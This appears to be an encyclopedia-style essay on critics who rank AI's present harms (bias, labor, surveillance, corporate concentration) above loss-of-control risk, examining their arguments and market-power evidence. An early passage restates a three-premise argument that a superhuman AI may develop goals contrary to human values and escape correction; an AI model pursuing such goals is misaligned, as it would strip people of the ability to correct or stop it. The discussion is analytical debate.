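# Present-Harm Critics on Frontier AI: Corporate Power, Labor, Surveillance and Bias as Grounds for Priority

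## The case for putting present harms first, and its original grounds

Present-harm critics of artificial intelligence hold that the harms AI already causes deserve priority over catastrophes it might cause later. They point to harms such as wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, expanding surveillance, deepfake pornography, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Most of the catastrophes involve humans losing control of AI systems, perhaps permanently. Since 2023, the critics and those who put these catastrophes first have argued in open letters, in the press and on social media about where governments, funders and researchers should direct their effort.

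Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike one that only plays chess or ranks search results. Misalignment is behavior by an AI system that pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to guide, defines it a little more broadly, as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms. It does not specify whether those intentions are a developer's, a user's or a whole society's.

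Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Definitions vary considerably. Bengio and colleagues require that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and they separately list a passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The two ideas only partly overlap, since a runaway AI system might do limited damage, and a nuclear war could cause human extinction with no AI involved.

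Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives an argument for expecting loss of control that has three premises. The first is that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world. The second is that people could build one in the not-too-distant future. The third is that unless they make sure its goals match human values, it may develop quite different goals and put those ahead of human welfare. The first two premises concern what AI can do, and the third concerns what it would aim at. Capability skepticism, the view that AI systems cannot do, or will not soon do, what their makers claim, is a reply to the first two.

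### *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave capability skepticism its best-known phrase, but it does not compare the harms it describes with loss of control. Bender and colleagues asked whether language models, which they define as systems that learn to predict a word or character from the text around it, could be too big. In 2019, Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. By early 2021, Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers in the field to pause and assess the downsides of this growth.

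"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best model design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The paper also questioned whether the people harmed by climate change would benefit from the models. Residents of the Maldives may lose their islands to the sea by 2100, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language they speak. It also argued that expensive models shut out researchers and languages without rich backers.

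A larger part of the paper concerns data. Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large scrape of the internet does not represent everybody. The developers of GPT-2 collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make this worse. The makers of one large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, which also removed some of the writing of gay and transgender communities. Models then learn the biases in their data. BERT, for example, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Because nobody had recorded what went into these datasets, faults were hard to trace to their source. Bender and colleagues say a dataset has documentation debt when it is undocumented and too large to document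 afterwards. They recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting no more data than the budget covers.

Bender and colleagues also argued that language models don't understand language. Languages pair forms (sounds, letters, signs) with meanings, they wrote, but a model's training data contains only the forms, so no understanding takes place however well the model scores on a test of it. They supported this with experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from the test questions, exposing what the models had relied on. They concluded that a language model stitches together sequences of linguistic forms according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning, because people automatically imagine a mind behind fluent text.

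Bender and colleagues argued that language models imitated the form of language well enough to fool people, not that they were too weak to be dangerous. Their examples include GPT-3 writing convincing posts for extremist message boards, and a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Larger models also leaked personal information from their training data more readily than smaller ones. Several of these harms get worse as the systems improve.

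### Two grounds, often stated together

The dispute between present-harm critics and people worried about extinction intensified in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support, but the paper's authors objected, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..." In May, according to Goudarzi (2023), over 350 executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

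Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, answered in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They offer two reasons and run them together. One is capability skepticism: large language models have no understanding of what their text means, "let alone the ability to reason", and work like enormous Magic 8 Balls whose answers the user interprets. The other reason is the claim of people already harmed. Landlords, hospitals and courts use these systems to discriminate, employers use them to underpay, and those on the receiving end are owed a response whatever the machines may one day do. (Bender and Hanna add that talk of extinction draws regulators away from such cases, which is a further argument and depends on evidence about attention.)

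Put in premises, the combined case looks roughly like this:

1. AI systems cannot do, and will not soon be able to do, what loss of control would require of them.
2. A danger that no existing or foreseeable system could bring about deserves little attention or money now.
3. AI systems are already doing people serious harm.
4. Serious harm to people now has a stronger claim on attention and money than a danger that deserves little of either.
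5. So present harms should come ahead of loss of control.

Premise 4 is close to trivial, which makes the argument attractive. People can put real injuries ahead of imaginary ones without a theory of justice or a view about future generations. But premise 4 is this easy to accept only because of premise 1, an empirical claim about machines that engineers are still changing. If capability rises far enough to make premise 1 false, premise 2 will no longer cover loss of control and premise 4 will no longer apply. The conclusion could still be true, but this argument would no longer support it.

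None of this affects premise 3, and wider use of better systems may well strengthen it. But a critic must then replace premise 4 with a bolder claim, such as that serious harm to people now takes priority even over a live danger of catastrophe later. That claim may be defensible, but it needs an argument. So the harm people already suffer can remain a reason to act as AI becomes more capable, but whether it remains a reason to put present harms first is a further question.

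However, "capability" here has to mean the abilities that would let a system evade correction, such as long-range planning and manipulating people, and a system might become very good at other things first. Even if premise 1 is false, that would not show that loss of control is likely, because Häggström's premise about goals would still need its own defense.

### Three versions of the conclusion

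"Present harms come first" can mean at least three things, and critics do not always tell their readers which one they intend. Call the general claim the priority conclusion. Its versions, each with a sentence of the kind its holders might write, are these:

- The balance version: "Discrimination by AI systems should get more attention and money than it gets now."
- The ranking version: "Stopping discrimination by AI systems should come ahead of preventing loss of control."
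- The dismissal version: "Loss of control is a fantasy and deserves little or no attention."

Bender and Hanna hold the dismissal version, since they contrast real harms with an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". So does Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes as calling existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Mitchell's remark to Reuters is harder to classify. Her objection to ignoring active harms, read strictly, supports only the balance version.

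The balance version requires much less than the others, and a person can accept it while ranking the risks the opposite way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who signed the May 2023 statement, does so. In a passage that Häggström reproduces, he calls replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but says in the same sentence that these "need to be confronted urgently". At the other extreme, the dismissal version requires that loss of control be impossible or vanishingly unlikely, and capability skepticism was the most direct way to argue for this.

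The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of capability, and they point to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, that take up the broader concerns. A critic who holds only the balance version need not object to this division of labor, but she would want to know whether those other bodies get comparable funding and attention.

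### The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

Commentators often describe the dispute as one between two fields, AI ethics and AI safety. According to Häggström, AI safety concentrates on existential risk, while AI ethics covers bias, misinformation, privacy, intellectual property and the carbon footprint of computing. He calls the difference mostly one of emphasis, and says his own work is on the safety side.

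Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, go further and treat the two camps as overlapping stereotypes. The names "ethics" and "safety" are misleading, because concern for people in the distant future is an ethical position, and a biased policing tool is surely a safety matter for the person it picks out. "Existential" can refer to the extinction of humanity or to threats to the existence of a particular person or community. The usual contrast between "near-term" and "long-term" risks is also misleading, because discrimination will persist for decades and some researchers expect problems controlling AI within this decade. Many people fit neither camp, and members of both support many of the same policies.

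Bristow and colleagues do find real differences between the camps, and two of them match the two grounds for priority. The camps disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, which Bristow and colleagues call arguably a root of the whole disagreement. They also differ, independently, in values. People on the safety side tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, whereas people on the ethics side give special weight to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. If that is right, evidence about capability could settle part of the disagreement but not the rest. It also means that working in AI ethics does not make someone a present-harm critic, since a researcher can spend a career on biased hiring software without believing that it matters more than loss of control.

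### What AI could do by December 2026

Evidence about AI capability has changed quickly. METR, a research organization, grades software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher recalled that the figure for the best model measured in January 2026 was about five hours. By May 8, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The tasks are tidy, self-contained problems in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR cautions that most jobs are messier. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. According to MoveTheNeedle.news'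 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

Bender still held to capability skepticism in the first half of 2026, months before the proof. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) maintains that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form" and suggests that testers may be reading reasoning into the output. That objection has some force against a chatbot's essay but much less against a proof in Lean, because a program checks the proof and no sympathetic reader fills in the gaps. She could reply that Claude helped to prove the theorem without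 grasping what a prime number is. That may be true, but then a system's lack of understanding no longer shows what it will be unable to do, and premise 1 was about what systems can do. Bender was also still stating both grounds together that spring. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that she told the BBC in May that companies make "unsubstantiated claims of power" while the environmental destruction and exploitation of labor go on. Other present-harm critics have dropped the complaint about unsubstantiated claims and kept the one about ongoing harms.

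## What critics now grant about AI capability

Critics who put present harms first disagree about how capable AI systems are. Bender and Hanna grant almost nothing. Others hold that the systems can do great damage without matching human intelligence, or that their exact ability matters little to the politics. A few writers on the left take seriously the possibility of a machine that could replace most human labor. Each concession weakens the premise that AI lacks the abilities that loss of control would require.

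### Rejecting the term and the claims

In her encyclopedia article, Bender rejects the term "artificial intelligence" before she addresses claims about capability. She argues that the term refers to no coherent set of technologies and began as marketing. John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a label that would tie together the diverse problems they hoped to study at Dartmouth in 1956 and appeal to a funder. The label now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, match photographs of faces and generate text. She argues that grouping them makes separate products look like one flexible learner, and that the fluency of chatbots makes quite different software seem more credible, such as programs that purport to identify criminals from a photograph.

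That last point is useful to anyone buying such software, because a chatbot's success is no evidence that the photograph program works. But Bender adds that the systems under the label are all purpose-built, which is a poor description of frontier models. A single frontier model can write software, translate and help prove a theorem. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a 2026 book by the journalist Garrison Lovely, also gives a reason to think the term is more coherent than it used to be. Lovely writes that since about 2012 one method, deep learning, has driven progress in nearly every branch of the field. In deep learning, a training program adjusts the numbers inside an artificial neural network until its outputs fit a mass of examples.

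Agents, AI systems that act through other software over many steps, pose a harder problem for someone who thinks these models only manipulate words. Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed agents in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, a May episode of their podcast, while commenting on clips from Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk. One panelist, David Krueger, had said that worries about losing control concern autonomous agents, not chatbots. Bender answered that an agent is a text generator that somebody has connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". Hanna said that the connections people give the system and the control they cede to it are what matter. She complained that Krueger's emphasis on autonomy shifted accountability away from the people in government and business who make those decisions.

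Hanna's point holds however capable AI is, because a hospital that connects an unreliable program to its equipment is responsible for the result. Bender's word "random" does imply a view about capability, and it is hard to reconcile with METR's measurements, because a system that took random actions would not finish a software task that takes an expert many hours. Their position is still the dismissal version, since neither conceded anything about loss of control. They regretted that Sanders mentioned labor and data centers and then spent most of his time on extinction, and Bender called the danger imagined.

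Some arguments in Bender's article rely less on AI being weak. She describes AI as a way to hide human labor, shift accountability and centralize power. One example is from Albania, where the prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender reasons that these decisions either are purely mechanical or, as she thinks far more likely, require judgment, in which case elected officials are shirking a duty. She adds that the chatbot's choices will amount to a lottery at best. If a much better model compared the bids more accurately than any official, her remark about the lottery would no longer apply, but her complaint that voters could hold nobody properly responsible still would.

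### Good enough to do damage

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, grants more than Bender does, but she thinks comparing AI with people is a mistake. The *Executive Summary* from her research group, the AI and Society Lab, calls generative AI "a very powerful technology" but denies that it is a human on a chip slowly getting smarter. The group compares it to the car. Early car makers saw the car as a replacement for the horse, so they advertised speed and cleaner streets, and they were right while there were only a few thousand cars. Mass ownership then brought suburbs, traffic jams, resource wars and climate change, which nobody could have predicted from a car's top speed. Tufekci's group thinks AI benchmarks mislead in a similar way, because they measure what one system does for one user.

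*Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses the term Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence for what people should fear. It argues that societies use difficulty as proof. When something takes effort, doing it tells others something about the person who did it, and a technology that makes it easy destroys that information.

Writing a tailored cover letter used to take an evening, so applicants mostly did it when they wanted the job, and employers could use the letters to identify keen applicants. If 20 of 100 applicants are keen, and 18 of them write tailored letters along with 8 of the other 80, then 18 of the 26 tailored letters, or about 69 percent, come from keen applicants. But if a language model writes a tailored letter for everyone in seconds, all 100 letters look alike. The chance that any given letter comes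 from a keen applicant is then 20 percent, which the employer already knew before reading any of them.

In this account, the model only has to write adequately, quickly and cheaply, not better than a good applicant. Each applicant who uses it gains a little or at least keeps up, but the employer loses a way to tell applicants apart. The employer may then rely on personal referrals or the name of a university, which favors people who already have connections or a well-known degree. Tufekci applies the same reasoning to proofs of accuracy, authenticity, sincerity and even being human.

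Her historical evidence is weaker than the mechanism. In the abstract, she blames the printing press for religious wars that killed proportionally more people than all later major wars and pandemics combined, but doctrine and dynastic rivalry also drove those wars. The mechanism doesn't depend on the analogy, though, and better AI makes the problem worse because more convincing forgeries are harder to detect.

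Tufekci considers fears of mass unemployment largely misplaced, partly because AI has repeatedly struggled to take over even customer service, according to King's College London's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), which reports a lecture she gave there on June 4. That reason reflects what systems have managed so far, and a few years of improvement could overturn it without affecting her argument about proof.

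In its summary, the lab accepts that many risks of powerful AI deserve attention, so its position is not the dismissal version. But it also calls some future scenarios far-fetched. The urgent challenge, it says, is that companies may tune chatbots to keep people talking, as social media companies tuned their feeds, and sell the resulting persuasive power to the highest bidder or the strongest government. This is close to the ranking version, and it comes from a group that thinks AI is very powerful.

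### The dispute over the left and AI

In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans's essay *The left is missing out on AI*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer, charged that the left as a movement had refused to engage seriously with the technology. As evidence, he mostly quotes critics on AI's capabilities. Four left-wing magazines (The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1) had all described language models as systems that merely predict, rearrange or match patterns in text. The science fiction and technology writer Cory Doctorow had called AI a word-guessing program. Bender and Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* attributed the heavy investment in such a limited technology to salespeople fooling investors and the public.

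Kagan-Kans traces this view to Bender's claim that a system trained only on the forms of language cannot "in principle" learn meaning. Because the claim is about what is possible in principle, no improvement in performance could count against it. He says Bender knows her position is philosophical, but many people who repeat it think they are reporting a measurement. He compares them to climate skeptics who point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, a correct figure that doesn't measure how much heat the gas traps.

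That diagnosis is persuasive. In one of his examples, from the fall of 2025, n+1 wrote that AI's improvement was already slowing and would stall. Three notably stronger models came out within weeks, and by the following May the best models METR tested had become too capable for its tasks to measure. But a collection of quotations cannot show how common a view is, and Kagan-Kans lists many exceptions, including Sanders, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores and the policy writer Matt Bruenig. He thinks the left's politicians are doing better on this issue than its intellectuals. He also grants that the technology industry earned some of this distrust by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrency.

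Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has written a sympathetic history of the Luddites, replied in his newsletter with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that polls routinely find Americans more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions have often succeeded in opposing data centers, and that the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over AI. Much of this, he argued, grew out of criticism from the left about jobs, energy and the use of artists' work without consent. He also suspected that people who call the left ignorant want to change the terms of the debate. (Aftermath took up a related remark of his, that most of the conversation serves as advertising.)

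Merchant and Kagan-Kans are largely answering different questions. The left could be winning over the public while many of its magazines misdescribe the technology. People may have excellent reasons to oppose a data center, but their opposition isn't evidence about whether progress in AI was about to stall.

Doctorow and others say that bosses are replacing workers with AI and also that the AI cannot do the work. Kagan-Kans considered this a contradiction too. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a podcast interview from July, Merchant in effect explains how both can be true. In the early 1800s, English stocking makers had to compete with the wide frame, a machine that produced pieces of cloth that less skilled workers could stitch together crudely. These stockings fell apart sooner than those a craftsman had knitted in one piece, but they were faster to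 make, and they ruined him anyway. Merchant accepts that AI can write code, although people still have to check it, and leaves open how far automation will spread. He says that for two centuries, what managers can do with a machine has mattered more than how powerful it is.

His interviewer, Jon Bateman, countered that if companies are using AI mainly as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted, and the technology then disappoints, the episode might end fairly quickly. Capability therefore affects how large the harm becomes and how long it lasts, even if AI that works poorly is enough to start it.

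### Whether capability matters politically

Catherine Bracy works at TechEquity, an advocacy group that leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organizations on AI policy in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she sided mostly with Kagan-Kans but agreed with Merchant that the left was not losing as badly as its critics thought. Many of her colleagues believe that AI is not a world-changing technology. She writes that whether they are wrong "doesn't really matter. At least not politically." She argues that AI is already reshaping society and that the left needs a program for that even if machines never match human intelligence.

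Yet Bracy also argues that dismissing AI is a political liability, because a movement that has called the technology unimportant cannot then tell a compelling story about protecting people from it. Her argument requires activists to accept that AI is consequential, but not to accept any particular forecast. She says that the systems are only getting more powerful. Her main complaint about the left is its language. Terms such as "algorithmic bias" don't move most people, she says, while conservatives talk about children, relationships and what it means to be human. She found common ground at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, and helped write a joint declaration there.

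Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026), in *A natural language interface for everyday life*, reach a related conclusion by a more theoretical route. They studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models on their own websites, concentrating on models from 2024 and 2025. They wanted to know what such descriptions do for the industry, whether or not they are accurate. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

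1. Companies present long lists of things a model can do. One OpenAI page runs from finding a yoga mat that won't slip to explaining nostalgia to a kindergartner.
2. These lists, and the tables of test scores that accompany them, treat very different human activities as interchangeable units.
3. Employers and policymakers had already learned to see workers this way, as bundles of skills that one can measure, rank and sell.
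4. A critic who shows that a model scores lower than its maker claims leaves this picture in place, because she still treats the activity as a detachable skill and the score as the thing to argue about.
5. So contesting the industry's power takes political organizing over work and living conditions, and corrections alone will not do it.

Zhang and colleagues accept that debunking, which they call ground-clearing, has some use. They do not concede that AI is highly capable, and they describe the goal of artificial general intelligence as "categorically impossible". But they set the question of capability aside because they think it is the wrong thing to argue about. This makes tactical sense, since a movement that bases its case on what models can't do loses part of that case whenever a new model does one of those things.

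The fourth step is the doubtful one. Marketing pages can show how companies sell their products, but they aren't evidence that readers come to see their own lives in those terms or that debunking draws effort away from organizing. Somebody also still has to find out what the systems do. A union deciding whether to bargain over layoffs or over pay for people who correct a machine's output needs to know which to expect.

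In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article for Prospect's November 2026 issue, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the real answer to claims that AI could kill everyone concerns their framing rather than their probabilities. A young researcher's resignation from Anthropic had set off a wave of alarm, and Ball objects that reporters assumed the people building AI must know best. That is a fair criticism of the reporters, but it doesn't show that the insiders are wrong about loss of control, because whether an AI system could escape correction depends on the system itself.

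### Taking the replacement of labor seriously

Lovely goes much further than any of these critics. His book, *Obsolete*, is about the AI industry's attempt to build what he calls the Obsoleting Machine, which would produce labor itself, whereas earlier machines produced goods. In the excerpt, Lovely proposes setting aside whether computers really think and asking what AI can do and how quickly that is changing. On a leading test of computer use, the best agent scored 12 percent in April 2024, compared with 72 percent for people. By February 2026, Anthropic reported a score slightly above the human one.

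Lovely also reports the awkward results. METR found that the maintainers of real software projects would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that had passed automatic tests. In another experiment, METR randomly barred experienced programmers from using AI on some of their tasks. The programmers thought early 2025 models made them about 20 percent more productive, but they got 19 percent less done with AI. A follow-up that began in August 2025 found returning participants nearly 20 percent more productive with it. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and would not take part. Lovely concludes that the Obsoleting Machine "does not yet exist", and that frontier models had not yet produced mass automation or a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which he announced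 in November 2026, after the book came out, makes the claim about discoveries look weaker.

According to *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a review in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Lovely treats human obsolescence as a problem of political economy, in which a tiny group with enormous resources is trying to make everyone else's work unnecessary. The reviewer describes a friend, a software engineer, whose colleagues now ask why he doesn't just give hard problems to Claude, which usually solves them within minutes. The friend minds that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority. Only a capable system could injure him in this way, and skeptics of AI capability have no good way to describe the injury.

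But the harm at the center of Lovely's book lies mostly in the future, so he is not a present-harm critic in the usual sense. He writes that whether the machine arrives in a few years or a few decades matters far less than whether it is possible. People worried about loss of control reason in the same way. Anyone who accepts that reasoning for lost work cannot reject loss of control merely because it has not happened yet, but could still reject it for lack of evidence that AI systems would pursue ends of their own. Lovely's main worry does not need that premise, because a machine that did exactly what its owners wanted could make workers obsolete.

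### Who changed position

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman says he changed his mind about AI. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) recalls agreeing for years with critics who called AI a con, and thinking that young researchers who worked on the danger of rogue AI were wasting their talent. He now says that the people who called AI a hoax have been wrong for a decade, while the people who said wild things about it have been right. Such a track record is good evidence about what AI will be able to do next, but weaker evidence about what goals AI systems would have, because forecasters can be right about capability and wrong about goals.

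In an earlier 2026 essay, *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman said that Bender, Gebru and Noam Chomsky had shared a central conviction that AI was about to hit a wall. That describes n+1's forecast well enough but is unfair to *Stochastic Parrots*, which warned about models that were growing fast and fooling people. Bregman's essay also calls power "the deepest risk of all", so he kept the critics' main theme when he dropped their view of the technology. By November he was also writing that the world might be heading for catastrophe, so in his case granting AI's capability did change the order of priorities.

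Some critics were already writing about corporate power by 2023, so conversions like his don't show that critics in general took up the subject because their claims about weak machines failed. The AI Now Institute, a research group, made tech companies' power the theme of its main report that year, and Bender cites work from 2022 in which the journalist Karen Hao and her colleagues likened AI to a colonial empire. Hao's comparison is not evidence that she has conceded anything about capability, since an empire can profit from poor technology as well as good. Better AI leaves the premises of critics who always argued this way intact, and it may give the companies they criticize much more power.

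## How capable AI concentrates corporate power

Concentration of power is the gathering of economic or political control in a few firms, states or people. In its 2023 report, the AI Now Institute called this the core problem that AI presents, arguing that AI depends on resources that only a handful of technology companies own. Several of the institute's staff had recently advised the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) makes this argument most fully.

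Chips, data centers and skilled researchers cost so much that few firms can build frontier models. Other firms and public bodies come to depend on those few, which can set prices and terms and choose who gets access. The few firms use their revenue and their investors' money to buy political influence, which helps them obtain rules that favor the leading companies. Like Lovely's worry about obsolete workers, this argument doesn't require an AI system to pursue goals of its own, but a critic does have to show that each step happens.

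### The price of entry

Brennan and colleagues date the pattern to about 2012, when it became clear that existing algorithms gave far better results with more data and computing power. This favored companies that already had plenty of both. Newcomers also had to recruit engineers who could use the hardware efficiently, a group the 2023 report describes as fairly small.

The bills have since grown much larger. In *Our latest work* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023, so its annual rate has risen about 90-fold. In November, Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81 billion, more than any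 previous initial public offering. But Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within twelve months, so the proceeds would cover little more than the first year.

Governments have trouble keeping up with AI companies' spending. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025), the European Commission announced a €20 billion initiative for "gigafactories" that would each house 100,000 AI chips. Anthropic must spend about that much every four months.

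Part of this barrier rests on what investors believe. Brennan and colleagues call the industry a bubble, and in 2025 they wrote that no profitable use of the technology existed or was even on the horizon. Anthropic's valuation was then $61.5 billion, about a twenty-fourth of what it became. That rise does not refute them, since bubbles raise prices too, and Anthropic still loses money under standard accounting rules. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), a chapter of the same report, also describes AI as having "little market demand", and this has aged badly. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply. (Some of that demand is investors' money at one remove, because AI companies buy computing with what they raise.)

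### Who depends on whom

The 2023 report compares AI startups to "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The startups rent servers from a few large companies and hope to be bought by one of them. The owner of a scarce input can also withhold it. That year, Microsoft threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers who were developing potential competitors to GPT-4.

By mid-2025, the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI had become more even, though hardly equal. Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, kept access to its intellectual property and sold OpenAI more than $1 billion of services a year. OpenAI's board could trigger a clause denying Microsoft access to OpenAI's most advanced technology. The AI Now Institute describes this as mutual dependence.

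Anthropic has similar ties to more companies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX, which has its own AI business, rents Anthropic space in two data center clusters for $1.25 billion a month. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* is less concerned, saying that Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, and so has more room for error than a smaller laboratory. This protects Anthropic against any one supplier but not much against suppliers of this kind as a group, and no small company could have made the same deals.

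The barnacle comparison now looks too simple, because Anthropic, a startup, has grown to rival the companies whose servers it rents. Brennan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the main players had hardly changed in two years, and the names on their list are still familiar. But Anthropic's rise shows that a newcomer can join them, at least with backing from Google and Amazon.

Ordinary customers have less to bargain with. Suppose a hospital builds its record-keeping around one company's model, and switching to a rival would cost $600,000 in testing and retraining. The supplier can add almost that much to the hospital's bills before leaving becomes worthwhile. If the rival's model is also worse and would cost the hospital an extra $200,000 a year in staff time, the supplier can add nearly that much every year as well. The supplier would have the pricing power that comes from switching costs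 even if its software were mediocre, but the additional yearly amount depends on having a better model than anyone else.

AI Now's examples mostly concern the first kind. Brennan and colleagues complain that cloud companies automatically upgrade business customers to new AI features and then raise the price. The 2023 report says many governments turned to the big technology companies for basic functions during the pandemic, and calls those companies a single point of failure.

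### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. Take an invented market in which four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1 percent each score 100. In their December 2023 merger guidelines, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. The hypothetical market is well above both thresholds. A merger of its two smallest firms would add 400 points, and the agencies presume that a merger is harmful when it adds more than 100 in a market this concentrated.

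Reliable market-share figures for AI are scarce. Menlo Ventures (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that Anthropic took 40 percent of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) of 2,770. Menlo's figures for 2023 were 50 percent for OpenAI, 12 for Anthropic and 7 for Google, which give 2,693 before counting anyone else. Both scores indicate a highly concentrated market, although OpenAI lost almost half its share between those years. A high score is therefore compatible with fierce competition for first place, which may matter more to customers than the score does.

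The index also leaves out much of what worries AI Now. It covers one market at a time, so it doesn't reflect who owns the chips and data centers that market depends on. If the firm with 40 percent of the invented market rented its computers from the firm with 20 percent, which also owned a stake in it, the index would still be 3,000. If the two behaved as one company, the score would be 60² + 30² + 10², or 4,600. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. Google is in roughly the supplier's position. It competes with Anthropic, supplies it and has funded it, so it may have less reason to undercut a rival whose success it shares.

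Market shares also don't show who controls a company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure the company calls novel. Through a company they own, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. Strategic business partners mostly hold nonvoting shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that seven technology companies were to receive nonvoting shares in a private sale alongside the public one. On most matters, the founders can outvote the members of the public who bought roughly 5 percent of the company in November.

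This arrangement limits what suppliers and shareholders can make Anthropic do for money, as intended. But it moves decisions from investors to seven founders and a board of trustees, so it doesn't disperse power. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one trusts the founders and trustees.

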